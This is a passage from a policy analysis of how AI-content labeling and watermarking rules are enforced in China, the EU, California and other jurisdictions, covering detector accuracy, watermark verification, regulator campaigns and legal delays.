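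Regulators haven't said how many detection errors they would accept. OCPL notes that China has no binding standard for how accurately platforms must detect AI content, only vague guidance, and that the EU's Code of Practice discusses error rates without setting any numbers. Platforms therefore have no accuracy standard to fail, whether they detect very little AI content or wrongly flag thousands of human artists.

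### Watermarks that outsiders can't verify

Checking whether a provider labels its content is easy when the label is metadata that anyone can read, but harder when it is a secret watermark. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) examines the text watermarks in Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Google has used one since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that all Claude models released after August 2 would have one.

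Both watermarks are added as the model writes. At each step the model has several acceptable next words, and a secret key makes some of them slightly more likely. The text reads normally, but software with the same key can count how often the favored words appear. Over a long enough passage, the count shows whether the text came from that model.

An outsider without the key can't tell whether the watermark is there. Neither company discloses how strong the watermark is, or whether it turns the watermark off for predictable text such as computer code, where the model has few words to choose between. A provider's detector doesn't fully solve the problem, because the provider decides how it works and who can use it.

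Nemecek and colleagues could test only the published version of Google's method, which they ran on two freely downloadable models. At a 1% false positive rate, their detector recognized 39% of watermarked 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 56 to 59% of 400-token passages. On code, it did little better than chance. The companies' own detectors may do better.

If a regulator finds no watermark in a short passage from Claude, it can't conclude that Anthropic broke the rules, because the passage may be too short or someone may have rewritten it. More testing from outside wouldn't settle the question. Pairs of matching outputs, with and without the watermark, would settle much of it, and Nemecek and colleagues argue that companies could supply these cheaply but have chosen not to. In this case, secrecy causes most of the detection cost, and a regulator with the power to demand documents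 could reduce it.

Watermarks can also produce unfair accusations. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes research on essays whose writers had used AI only for permitted editing. The AI had changed more words in essays by non-native English speakers than in those by native speakers, so the non-native speakers' essays carried stronger watermarks and were more likely to set off a detector. The paper reviews seven major test suites for watermarks, only one of which reports results by language or by group of people.

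### The case for and against public detectors

California's law and the EU's Code both call for public detectors. Legal scholar Paul Friedl warns of a "detection dilemma" in *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), in which detectors become easier to evade as they become more widely available. Someone trying to hide a file's origin can use the detector to check whether they have succeeded.

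The Code restricts access only for detectors of free-form text. For images, audio and video, it makes free public access the default. Friedl objects that determined bad actors have the most to gain in these formats.

But public detectors also make enforcement easier. Journalists and researchers can use them to check whether a company recognizes its own output, which otherwise only the company would know. They also let viewers check a suspicious clip and let someone facing a false accusation test the evidence. Restricting access would do little to stop the most determined evaders, who can choose a generator that adds no mark.

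The amount of detail a detector gives matters, as does who can use it. A detailed score would let researchers measure error rates properly, but it would also let evaders see how close a file is to passing. A provider could give the public a yes or no and reserve scores for approved researchers and regulators. Nemecek and colleagues also mention watermarks that anyone can check with a public key but nobody can forge with it. People would no longer have to take the provider's word for the result, but evaders could also use the key to check their own files.

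For marked files, the case for public detectors seems stronger. They help enforcement immediately by letting almost anyone do the cheap checks, and people who would use them to evade detection have other ways to do so. The dilemma is more serious for classifiers, because they are the only defense left once a mark is gone. For that reason, Friedl thinks the Code undervalues classifiers and argues that large AI providers, who know their own models best, should share the work of building them.

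### Models that anyone can run

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. Its developer can supply a watermarking tool, but the person running the model can leave the tool out. The 2025 audit of image generators often couldn't find the developers' watermark in apps built on such models.

This leaves regulators with little to inspect. They can test a commercial service by using it, but they can't test software on a private laptop. The person running that software may also fall under the EU's exemption for personal use, and will rarely reach California's threshold of a million monthly users. California's coming rule for hosting sites may reduce the supply of new generators that don't mark their output, but it won't affect copies people already have.

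Open-weight models account for 16 of the 26 recent generators in Ding and colleagues' test, too many to treat as an exception. Their share of unlabeled posts could differ, because many people may prefer the convenience of a commercial app. None of the audits measured that share, so the size of the gap is unknown.

Open models do help detection in one way, because anyone building a classifier can run them and produce as many training images as they need, as Ding and colleagues did with 15 of them. With a closed commercial model, researchers have to pay for images or reuse other people's. But a classifier trained this way still produces only a probability, and it can't identify who made the image.

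### Which failures the cost of detection explains

The audits showed that missing public detectors and unlabeled files with readable metadata are easy to find. If a regulator can legally act on them but doesn't, the reason must be something other than detection cost, such as a lack of staff or a decision to be lenient.

Detection cost is a good explanation for why labeling rules go unenforced on AI posts that reach a platform without any mark, especially short texts, photographs with small AI edits and images from unfamiliar or privately run generators. Violations in these cases are hard to prove, however strict the regulator is. Larger fines would also be risky, because some would fall on people who had used no AI.

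Platforms have less excuse than regulators, because they can respond to weak evidence with something milder than a fine. Suppose a platform sets its cutoff so high that its classifier catches only half of AI posts but wrongly flags 0.1% of human ones. With 9 million posts a day, 10% of them AI-made, it would label 450,000 AI posts correctly and 8,100 human posts wrongly, so about 98% of its labels would be right. Pangram already did better than this on long text. Every image detector in Yu and colleagues' test had a false positive rate of at least 1.4% at the settings used, so a platform would need a stricter cutoff for images and would catch fewer AI-made ones.

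A creator whose work is wrongly labeled can appeal, and may lose a few views in the meantime. If a regulator fined creators on the same evidence, it would punish 8,100 innocent people a day. Requiring several flags before acting against an account would help less than one might expect, because if the software misclassifies an artist's work once because of its style, it will probably do so again.

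## China's enforcement record

China has required labels on some synthetic media since 2020, so it has the longest enforcement record of any country. Little enforcement was visible for most of that time. Since November 2025, its regulators have announced removals, warnings or new orders every few months, but they have published almost nothing about what share of AI posts now carries a label.

Two agencies handle most enforcement, according to OCPL. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) inspects providers, platforms and app stores, mainly through campaigns called Qinglang ("clean and bright"). The Ministry of Public Security runs its own campaigns, called Jingwang ("cleaning the web"), against people who use AI to spread fake news. In August 2026, police publicized 14 cases of online rumors about businesses, several of which involved AI. In one, a man had posted an AI-made video of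 a car crash on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Most of the people involved received administrative penalties. Police punished them for spreading false stories, and Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) does not mention labels.

### Five quiet years

China's first labeling requirement took effect in January 2020 and covered sound and video made with deep learning or virtual reality. From March 2022, platforms that found unlabeled synthetic content had to label it before distributing it further. In January 2023, the requirements expanded to text and images and began to include hidden marks.

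Little visible enforcement followed. Leniency may be part of the reason, but the 2020 rule required only a "prominent" label and gave no technical details, so inspectors had no measurements to check. Agencies may also have issued warnings without publishing them.

The national standard that took effect with the Measures in September 2025 sets specific measurements for labels. Label text on an image, for example, must measure at least 5% of the image's shortest side. Regulators acted within three months, on 25 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. They summoned the operators of "a batch of" mobile apps that had failed to label AI content properly and gave them deadlines for corrections. They also had apps removed from app stores or shut down, according to MLex's *China moves against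 mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025).

### The actions of 2026

In February 2026, shortly before the Lunar New Year, the CAC turned to people who post AI content. It announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. TechNode describes this as a campaign against AI content published without proper labels. The violations included invented stories and impersonation of public figures. The CAC didn't say how many accounts it had punished only for leaving off a label.

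Over the next month, six large platforms reviewed their short videos under CAC orders. They removed more than 37,000 videos, labeled more than 600,000 and suspended over 3,400 accounts, according to MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026). These figures also cover staged dramas and disguised marketing. Still, the platforms labeled about 16 videos for each one they removed, and labeling fits the purpose of the rules better than deletion does.

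On 28 April the CAC said inspectors had found that three ByteDance products failed to label AI content effectively: the video editor Jianying, the Chinese version of CapCut; Catbox, an app for chatting with AI characters; and the image and video generator Dreamina. Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalized the staff responsible, as Jiang (2026) reports in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*. The CAC disclosed no fine, and Reuters' *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) notes that it gave no details of the penalties.

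In May the CAC barred people from publishing a short video without first choosing a label from a fixed list, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). The labels are fictional or dramatized content, AI-generated content, marketing information, reposted content and personal opinions. People who film real events can choose "no label required", which viewers don't see. In March the regulator had told 12 major platforms to test and improve their labeling tools (Yicai Global, 2026).

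The large platforms introduced the compulsory choice on 14 June. *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026), a commentary on the state-run news site China.com.cn, adds that an "AI-generated" notice must appear within the first three seconds of an AI video and take up at least 5% of the picture's width. Platforms must refuse to distribute videos that don't comply. The commentary also says they must build detection models and strictly review suspected AI content. In February, however, Yu Yonghe of the CAC wrote that the rules did not make detection mandatory.

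A compulsory choice solves the problem of creators who forget or don't know the rule. It doesn't stop creators from lying, and viewers can't challenge a false "no label required" declaration because they can't see it. It does make a violation easier to prove, since the platform now holds a false declaration instead of an empty box. If creators can pick only one label, as Xinhua's description suggests, someone who makes an advertisement with AI could truthfully choose "marketing information" without disclosing the use of AI.

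The largest totals came on 2 September, from a nationwide campaign against AI misuse. Authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign's listed targets were false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. Missing labels weren't on the list, although the CAC reported that chatbot companies had improved their labeling and app stores had rechecked apps already on sale.

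Two weeks later the CAC published ten enforcement cases, one of which concerned labels. A company in Sichuan offered AI chat and image generation through a mini-program, a small app that works inside WeChat. Its output had no visible labels, even on exported files, and no metadata marks. The company had also skipped a required security assessment. Regulators ordered the mini-program offline.

*Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026), a commentary for companies that handle Chinese data, concludes that the labeling rules are now being enforced. Regulators had already shut down apps the previous November, so the penalty wasn't new, but the level of detail was. Inspectors had evidently exported files and checked their metadata, which takes minutes and doesn't require a classifier.

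The CAC announced another drive on 6 November, this time against AI impersonation of public figures. Platforms cleared more than 47,000 items and acted against 3,961 accounts, according to *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026), a report on China.com.cn. Some accounts had used cloned faces and voices to sell goods, and two had spread rumors about public figures, such as a false claim that one had Alzheimer's disease. The CAC said it had also dealt with platforms where the problem was serious, but it did not name the platforms or specify the penalties.

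### What the totals leave out

The removal figures show how active the authorities were. Judging whether enforcement worked would also require knowing how much unlabeled AI content there was before and after, which nobody has published.

These totals are small compared with the flow of new material. OCPL puts video uploads across the Chinese internet at more than 130 million a day. February's 543,000 items equal about 0.4% of one day's videos, and the 5.61 million items announced in September equal about 4%. This comparison understates enforcement because most uploads aren't AI-made. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) puts China's production of AI audio and video clips in 2025 at more than 2 billion, or about 5.5 million a day. The February action removed the equivalent of a tenth of that daily output. Many of those clips never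 reach a platform, but production had grown 14-fold in a year, so the daily figure for 2026 is probably much higher.

A campaign could work without removing much, if the publicity frightened other creators into labeling their videos. Removal totals can't show that either.

Officials also publish counts of labels. According to Yu's article, translated by Geopolitechs, chatbots and generators such as Doubao and DeepSeek labeled more than 150 billion items in the first four months. By September 2026 the figure for Beijing alone was 597 billion, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026). But these counts include text, so even a private chatbot answer can add to the total. Over the four months Yu covers, social platforms added notices to 220 million items, about one for every 680 labeled at the source. None of these figures shows how many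 AI posts went out without a notice.

There are a few signs of change. In a survey Yu cites, taken one month after the rules began, 76.4% of internet users had noticed more labels. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) cites university researchers who found that in one investigation of AI-made fake news, the average time needed to trace those responsible fell from 72 hours to 12. Both claims come through official channels, and the committee that oversees the labeling standard ran the survey. Still, labels have probably become more common, since the main apps now prompt for them.

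Outside observers kept finding unlabeled videos. ChinaTalk reported many in February, including distorted landscapes and invented ancient towns that could fool a casual viewer. OCPL found many more on WeChat and Rednote in early June, after another Qinglang campaign had begun. Both reports are impressions from browsing. ChinaTalk's came within days of the February announcement, too soon to judge any lasting effect. Both also predate the compulsory choice of 14 June, so they can't show whether it worked. An upload test could show that, but Indicator and Rijsbosch and colleagues ran theirs on TikTok and Western platforms, not on Douyin, Kuaishou or Rednote.

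### Does China spare its AI industry?

It is natural to suspect that Chinese regulators are holding back on enforcement, because the country treats AI as a national priority. The government's AI Plus plan, which aims to spread AI through the economy, came out at almost the same time as the labeling rules, and IAPP's *China releases AI Plus plan, rolls out AI labeling law* covers both. ChinaTalk describes AI video as a pillar of that strategy because it supplies online shops with product demonstrations and streaming services with cheap short dramas. State television also broadcasts AI-made programs.

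Some of the agencies that police AI content also promote it. The National Radio and Television Administration, which co-signed the Measures, has punished people who use AI to alter classic films and television series. It also hosts yearly competitions for AI-made content and runs training campaigns with the major platforms. OCPL describes the administration's enforcement as limited compared with that of the CAC or the police.

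The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang makes the broadest case for this view in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. She argues that China's AI laws look restrictive but give the public little protection, and that their main effect is to assure companies that the state wants growth. She calls this approach strategically lenient. Zhang made this argument before the Measures took effect, so the record since then is a fair test of it.

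The announced penalties seem at first to support her. ByteDance, one of China's most important AI companies, got a warning, while an unnamed company in Sichuan lost its product. The table compares those cases with others, including the rest of the ten that the CAC published in September. *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (新华网, Xinhua's Chinese site, 2026) includes all ten in full.

| Target | What regulators found | What they announced |
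|---|---|---|
| Batch of mobile apps, November 2025 | Missing or inadequate AI labels | Summons and correction orders; removals from app stores or shutdowns |
| Three ByteDance products, April 2026 | Ineffective AI labels | Summons, correction order, warnings, penalties for staff |
| Sichuan mini-program, September 2026 | No visible labels or metadata marks; no security assessment | Product taken offline |
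| Two Jiangsu AI websites, September 2026 | No security assessment | Correction order, warning, action against staff |
| Two app and device makers, September 2026 | Weak protection or excessive collection of personal data | Correction orders and warnings |
| Six other organizations, September 2026 | Security failures or misuse of personal data | Fines, some with warnings |

The contrast between ByteDance and the Sichuan company is weaker evidence than it looks, because their violations differed. The Sichuan company's mini-program labeled nothing and had never passed a security assessment. ByteDance's Dreamina put a visible watermark on free users' output, and the CAC accused ByteDance of labeling ineffectively, not of ignoring the rules. Closing Jianying would also have cut off many people who use it to edit ordinary home videos, so a regulator might hesitate to do that even if it had no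 wish to protect ByteDance.

The operator of the two Jiangsu websites had also skipped the security assessment but received only a correction order and a warning. The missing labels therefore probably contributed to the harsher outcome in Sichuan, though a mini-program may just be easier to switch off than a website.

More significantly, none of the labeling announcements mentions a fine, while six of the ten September cases led to fines, all for security or privacy violations. This may be partly because the Measures set no fines of their own. Experts told Xinhua in February that the penalties for breaking them were still unclear. But the CAC found that ByteDance had also violated the Cybersecurity Law, one of the laws behind the September fines. That law's penalties vary by duty, so a fine for poor labeling may not have been available. If one was, the regulator chose not to impose it or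 not to announce it.

Chinese regulators have been willing to punish large technology companies. The market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in 2021 for abusing its dominance, and the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi just over 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in 2022 for mishandling data. These cases show that being a national champion doesn't guarantee protection, and that the CAC can punish a very large company when its leaders want to. But both fines came when the government was reining in the whole sector, so they are weaker evidence of its attitude now that it is racing to develop AI.

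The rise in activity during 2026 is also evidence that the CAC was not simply sparing the industry. An agency with that aim would probably not have publicly named ByteDance, punished its staff and then redesigned the upload process of every major video platform. The CAC knew about violations and acted on them, but it stopped at correction, at least for the large companies.

Limited capacity explains other gaps. The CAC relies on platforms to review posts, but small sites lack the skills to do much of this. Provincial offices assess AI services with varying rigor, and research from the police ministry has noted that the ministry's mandate overlaps with the CAC's. Clips from foreign generators such as Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora are popular in China. ChinaTalk points out that only Chinese companies have to write the metadata that Chinese platforms look for, so these clips can arrive without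 a mark the platforms can read.

Limited enforcement capacity is a weak explanation for the open trade in label-removal tools. Article 10 of the Measures forbids supplying them, yet Xinhua's reporters found them in February with a simple search of shopping and social media sites. Basic tools cost 9.9 yuan, about $1.40, and customized services cost thousands of yuan. Yu promised firm action against the sellers that month, and OCPL lists them among the CAC's targets but reports that they could still be found months later. Sellers who lose an account can open another, so their persistence doesn't prove that officials ignore them, but it does show that officials have not made even this easily found violation a high enough priority to drive it off the market.

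ChinaTalk reports a similar pattern in what circulates. Political dissent and joke videos of Mao Zedong are rare, while AI clips mocking the United States spread with little trouble. Beijing evidently can suppress content when it cares enough. But some of the difference is due to how hard each kind of content is to detect, since software can learn to recognize Mao's face, while an unlabeled AI-generated mountain view may show no sign that AI made it.

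Forbearance plausibly explains the mild penalties on large companies, but only weakly explains the unlabeled videos that ordinary users post. A second finding against the same ByteDance products would help test this explanation. Yu reserved strict treatment for platforms that repeatedly refuse to fix problems, so another warning would be much harder to attribute to forbearance than the first.

### A tolerable range

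Zilan Qian, who wrote OCPL's analysis, instead thinks the regulators judge whether the amount of noncompliance is tolerable, and aren't trying to get every AI video labeled because they can't. While noncompliance stays tolerable, they may leave visible evasion alone. Recurring campaigns remind everyone that the regulator is watching, and officials can adjust the pressure without setting a permanent standard for how well platforms must detect AI content.

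The regulator in Qian's account accepts some violations because pursuing all of them would cost too much and would also catch human artists whose work looks AI-generated. This resembles forbearance from the outside, but the motive isn't to protect the industry.

Officials' choice of targets fits her account well. In February, September and November, they publicized cases of fabricated news, impersonation and harm to minors. An unlabeled AI landscape breaks the same rule as an unlabeled fake disaster, but there is little sign in the record of anyone being punished for the landscape. In practice, a missing label seems to matter most when the content is already objectionable for another reason.

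Her account is hard to disprove, though, because no agency has stated where the tolerable range ends. Any quiet period can be described as within the range, and any campaign as a response to leaving it. Evidence that campaigns reliably follow measured rises in deception would support her account. The February action came just as ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 was going viral, but also before the Lunar New Year, so its timing fits more than one explanation.

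The arrangement has a downside for users, because companies don't know how much detection is enough and a platform under pressure from a campaign may flag too much. *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026), a report on the Beijing Daily's website, 京报网, describes the Beijing Internet Court's ruling in one such case. A platform had decided that a user's short written answer was unlabeled AI text, hidden it and barred him from posting for a day. The user insisted he had written it himself. The platform replied that software and a human reviewer had both identified it as AI, and that it couldn't explain how because the method was a trade secret.

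The court ruled for the user. People don't keep drafts of a quick online answer, so it would have been unreasonable to ask him to prove authorship. Because the platform controlled the software, it had to give a reasonable explanation of the result. It hadn't, so the court found that it had broken its contract with him and ordered it to restore the answer and delete the violation from his record. Chinese platforms now risk a CAC summons for missing AI content and lawsuits from users for flagging human work without good grounds.

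### Binding every party

Binding every party in the chain has helped regulators mainly by letting them choose the one that is easiest to reach. Without having to find the person behind an anonymous account, they had apps pulled from stores, examined the files a mini-program exported, and got six platforms to review old videos.

Registration also helps, because it gives the regulator a list of companies to inspect, each with a product to lose. AI services that can influence public opinion must file with the CAC before launch. By 31 October 2026, the CAC had accepted 1,245 filings, and local offices had registered another 955 apps and functions built on filed models, according to 央视网's *国家网信办：9—10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), a notice from China's state broadcaster. The campaign reported in September dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, slightly more than the whole list, so many of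 the offenders were probably not on it.

Compliance still weakens along the chain of responsible parties. Adding more parties hasn't stopped creators from stripping the metadata and making false declarations, and it doesn't reach foreign generators whose clips enter China.

Much of China's capacity for this work also comes from censorship. Three weeks after the labeling rules took effect, the CAC began a two-month campaign against content that spreads "pessimistic and negative sentiments" (Global Voices, *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online*, 2025). The platforms that receive such orders already have the reviewers and filters that a labeling campaign needs, and they are used to obeying. They delete posts in bulk at an agency's request, usually giving the people targeted little chance to object first. The faster tracing that Xinhua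 reported can also serve censorship, because investigators can use the same hidden marks to find satirists as well as fraudsters.

A government bound by free speech law could adopt the compulsory choice at upload, the technical standard or the inspection of exported files without China's broad powers to remove content. It couldn't order the deletion of 5.61 million items under headings as broad as "vulgar content", and the removal totals that make China's enforcement look vigorous depend largely on those powers.

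## Delay and early enforcement in the EU, the United States, South Korea and India

The labeling duties in the EU, California, South Korea and India are all less than a year old, and governments postponed or loosened several of them before punishing anyone. A postponement can mean that a government is shielding its AI companies, that its regulator isn't ready, or that nobody has settled how companies should comply. If the regulator still does nothing once it has staff and clear technical rules, shielding companies is the only one of these explanations left.

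### Four more months for existing generators

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the EU's AI Act a few days before the labeling duties began. Providers whose generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 got until 2 December to mark their output in machine-readable form. Providers of generators launched later had to comply at once. Deployers got no extension and had to disclose deepfakes from 2 August.

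The European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. According to a summary on agentliability-eu.pages.dev, an earlier version would have given existing generators six months, until 2 February 2027, so legislators cut the delay by a third. Officially, the delay gives providers time to adapt "without disrupting the market". The law mentions consultations with stakeholders about the AI Act's general burdens but doesn't identify who asked for more time on marking.

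Defenders of the delay can argue that providers had little time to comply. The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 June. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and the final Guidelines followed on 20 July. A provider that waited for the final wording had 13 days to change a product that millions of people might already be using. Many had substantial changes to make, because the Code calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, while most files in the September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues carried only metadata. On this view, a short grace period lets firms install lasting marks instead of rushing out weak ones, and regulators avoid fining companies that had followed a draft in good faith.

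Missing technology is a weaker justification. The Commission and the AI Board concluded that no single technique meets all the legal criteria, and Faegre Drinker notes that robust methods remain scarce, particularly for text. But a text generator launched on 3 August faced the same difficulty and got no extra time. The Omnibus cites late standards and late national authorities when it postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, some of them until August 2028, but it cites neither as a reason to delay marking.

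The cost of changing a running product seems a much better explanation for treating old and new generators differently. Even that explanation has limits, because the AI Act had been in force for two years and eight of the ten large developers in the 2025 audit were already marking their images.

The delay protected companies from disruption, which was its stated purpose. Still, it is a poor example of forbearance, because existing generators had no marking duty to enforce during those four months. The same law banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and strengthened the EU's enforcement powers. Legislators would have had little reason to do either if they had only wanted to shield the industry.

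### Concessions that last longer

Some of the changes have no end date. The Omnibus lowered the maximum fine for small mid-caps, which are fairly small companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. Their maximum used to be €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and is now whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

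For a mid-cap company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine falls from €15 million to €3 million. If the company saves €2 million a year by not marking AI content, complying is cheaper only when the yearly chance of receiving the maximum fine exceeds about 13% under the old limit, or 67% under the new one. Few regulators catch and punish violators reliably enough to reach 67%, so the lower maximum may weaken deterrence more than the four-month delay did.

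The final Guidelines also exempted AI translations and some output used only inside closed industrial systems. They were stricter on advertising, which Reed Smith thinks will rarely qualify for the lighter disclosure allowed for creative work.

One clarification could make cases against deployers harder to prove. Images, audio and video generated before 2 August 2026 need no label, even if someone publishes them later. The best evidence of when a file was made is usually its metadata, which platforms tend to delete. A company caught with an unlabeled deepfake in December could say it made the file in July, unless the file shows something that happened later. For text on matters of public interest, the rule depends on the publication date instead, which anyone can check.

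### Who can act against whom

The Omnibus gives the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for AI systems when the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest, including deployers that use another company's system. The table shows examples of how this works for labeling.

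| Suspected failure | Who can act |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini produces an image without a machine-readable mark | AI Office |
| A small photo app built on another company's model leaves out the mark | National authority |
| A generator built into TikTok leaves out the mark | AI Office |
| An advertising agency publishes an unlabeled deepfake made with Gemini | National authority |
| Instagram shows no label on a user's deepfake | European Commission under the Digital Services Act, if the failure is part of a systemic risk |

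Any of three sets of officials may therefore be responsible for a single video, depending on where the label went missing. National authorities can ask the AI Office to look into a system it supervises, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

For those systems, the AI Office can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to give access to its AI system and explain how it works. These powers could solve the problem that Nemecek and colleagues describe with secret text watermarks. The AI Office can also act on complaints, so a group that finds missing marks could send in its test results.

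If a company ignores an order to comply, the AI Office can add a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could owe about €1.4 million a day, while California's penalty is $5,000 for each daily violation. The AI Office can also charge violators for the cost of investigating them, which eases the budget problem that limits most regulators. It must publish its decisions on violations, including the companies' names and any penalties.

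National authorities are less ready. The European Parliament and Council cite the late creation of these authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported on 6 August that Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor and that people there had no way to file complaints. Denmark's delay doesn't show whether the other 26 member states are ready. But where no authority is ready, nobody can pursue the small apps and local deployers that the AI Office doesn't cover. In the 2025 audit, the small apps marked their images far less often than the big developers did.

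The AI Office's capacity is also limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates advanced AI models. That unit doesn't enforce labeling, but its size suggests how few AI specialists the Commission has overall. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, without setting a number.

### Signing the Code as a route to lighter supervision

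By 18 November, 266 organizations had signed the Code of Practice, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers. That section is also open to model developers and to firms that sell marking or detection tools, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much AI content the Code covers.

Of the companies in Indicator's August census of detectors, Adobe, ElevenLabs, HeyGen, Midjourney, Suno, TikTok and xAI, which makes Grok, have not signed the providers' section. Of the ten tools that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested in September, only Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's come from signatories. Black Forest Labs signed, but its signature doesn't bind the independent apps that run its models without its watermark.

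Companies that haven't signed the Code of Practice may still mark their output. Grok and Adobe's Firefly added signed metadata in the September test. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) names ElevenLabs as one of Google's partners on transparency tools.

Signing the Code of Practice affects how closely regulators look at a company. In *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the European Commission promises signatories that enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code. Authorities may also reduce a signatory's fine, while companies that haven't signed can expect more questions.

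This resembles Harrington's lenient and strict groups of firms, except that a company enters the lenient group by making a promise instead of passing an inspection. The arrangement can still save the regulator work if the regulator tests signatories' output and treats those that break the promise more strictly. Otherwise, a company can avoid attention simply by signing.

### No known labeling case in the EU so far

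No case under Article 50, the AI Act's labeling article, had become public by early December. On 1 September, the Commission sent its first requests for information under its new powers to more than 30 companies. The requests covered safety, security and copyright (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

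*Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) lists the transparency duties, which include labeling, among the topics of the AI Board's September meeting. Uuk's account of the November meeting says member states compared their experience of market surveillance and banned practices, but it doesn't mention labeling. Uuk also describes an open letter from civil society groups and researchers that urges EU leaders to enforce the AI Act in full, but the letter is about the dangers of the most advanced models. A small regulator dealing with AI agents that break into other companies' computers may reasonably put off acting on missing watermarks.

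The Commission can also act against platforms under the Digital Services Act. Its best-known case involving AI images, opened against X in January 2026, concerns sexualized pictures made with Grok and how X handled that risk, not missing labels. It is unclear whether the Commission has raised labeling privately with any platform, because it often publishes little before it reaches preliminary findings.

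It is too early to call this forbearance, because existing generators had been under the marking duty for only three days by 5 December. If a national authority complained to the AI Office on the first day, the AI Office could take until early April 2027 to say whether it would investigate. It also has five years to pursue a violation, so a slow start doesn't prevent it from acting later.

But some violations should now be easy to find. In September, Luma's image and video carried no machine-readable mark that Rijsbosch and colleagues could detect. If Luma's generator was already on the EU market in August, leaving its output unmarked was legal until 2 December. An official could repeat the test in a few minutes, and Luma would have to show how anyone can detect its output. The results of such checks in the first half of 2027 will be better evidence of the EU's intentions than the empty enforcement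 record is now.

The duty has already changed what some companies do, without a fine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was adding a watermark to text from future Claude models to comply with the AI Act. The 2 December deadline also covers older systems that a provider still offers, so marking only new systems wouldn't satisfy the law.

Critics objected that a watermark must make writing worse because it influences which words the model picks. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed a threshold of roughly 150 words with major providers. That threshold may protect quality, but it doesn't ensure detection. Google's published method missed most passages of that length in Nemecek and colleagues' test. A regulator could therefore have a technical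 reason to go slowly, at least for short texts.

### California's first four months

A 2025 amendment moved the start of California's AI Transparency Act from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's duties. That gave large providers seven more months and let them prepare for both laws at once. The delay clearly helped the companies that make AI generators, but the amendment also placed new duties on platforms, model-hosting sites and device makers, so it is unlikely to have been meant mainly to protect the technology industry.

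The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can all sue under the Act, which should make it harder for one reluctant official to block enforcement. They could start with the seven companies that Indicator's August census found had no public detector. Gonzalez describes those findings in *Compliance Week* but reports no lawsuit.

Four months is a short time to bring a first case under a new law. The officials may still be deciding which companies have more than a million monthly users, or giving companies a chance to respond before suing.

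The state also loses less by waiting than it would under a formal grace period, because penalties keep accruing. At one violation a day, a company that had never offered a detector would owe about $630,000 by 5 December, which officials could still claim later. That amount is too small to worry the largest companies.

Upload tests will matter more once California's platform duties begin on 1 January 2027. Most tests so far measured what platforms did voluntarily, but from then on a large platform that fails in the same way could be breaking state law.

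### Pressure from Washington

The federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Under the order, states whose laws the administration considers too burdensome could also lose some broadband funding. The administration argues that 50 different sets of rules would be hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and would slow American companies as they compete with other countries.

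The executive order is an open attempt to protect the industry from state regulation. But it can't repeal a state law, so California's duties remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Until then, the order can protect the industry only by making state officials more cautious about bringing cases that could lead to a costly fight with the federal government.

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026) reports that six major AI developers signed one at the White House on 30 September 2026, and that Trump called it "morally binding". The commitment has no federal enforcement mechanism.

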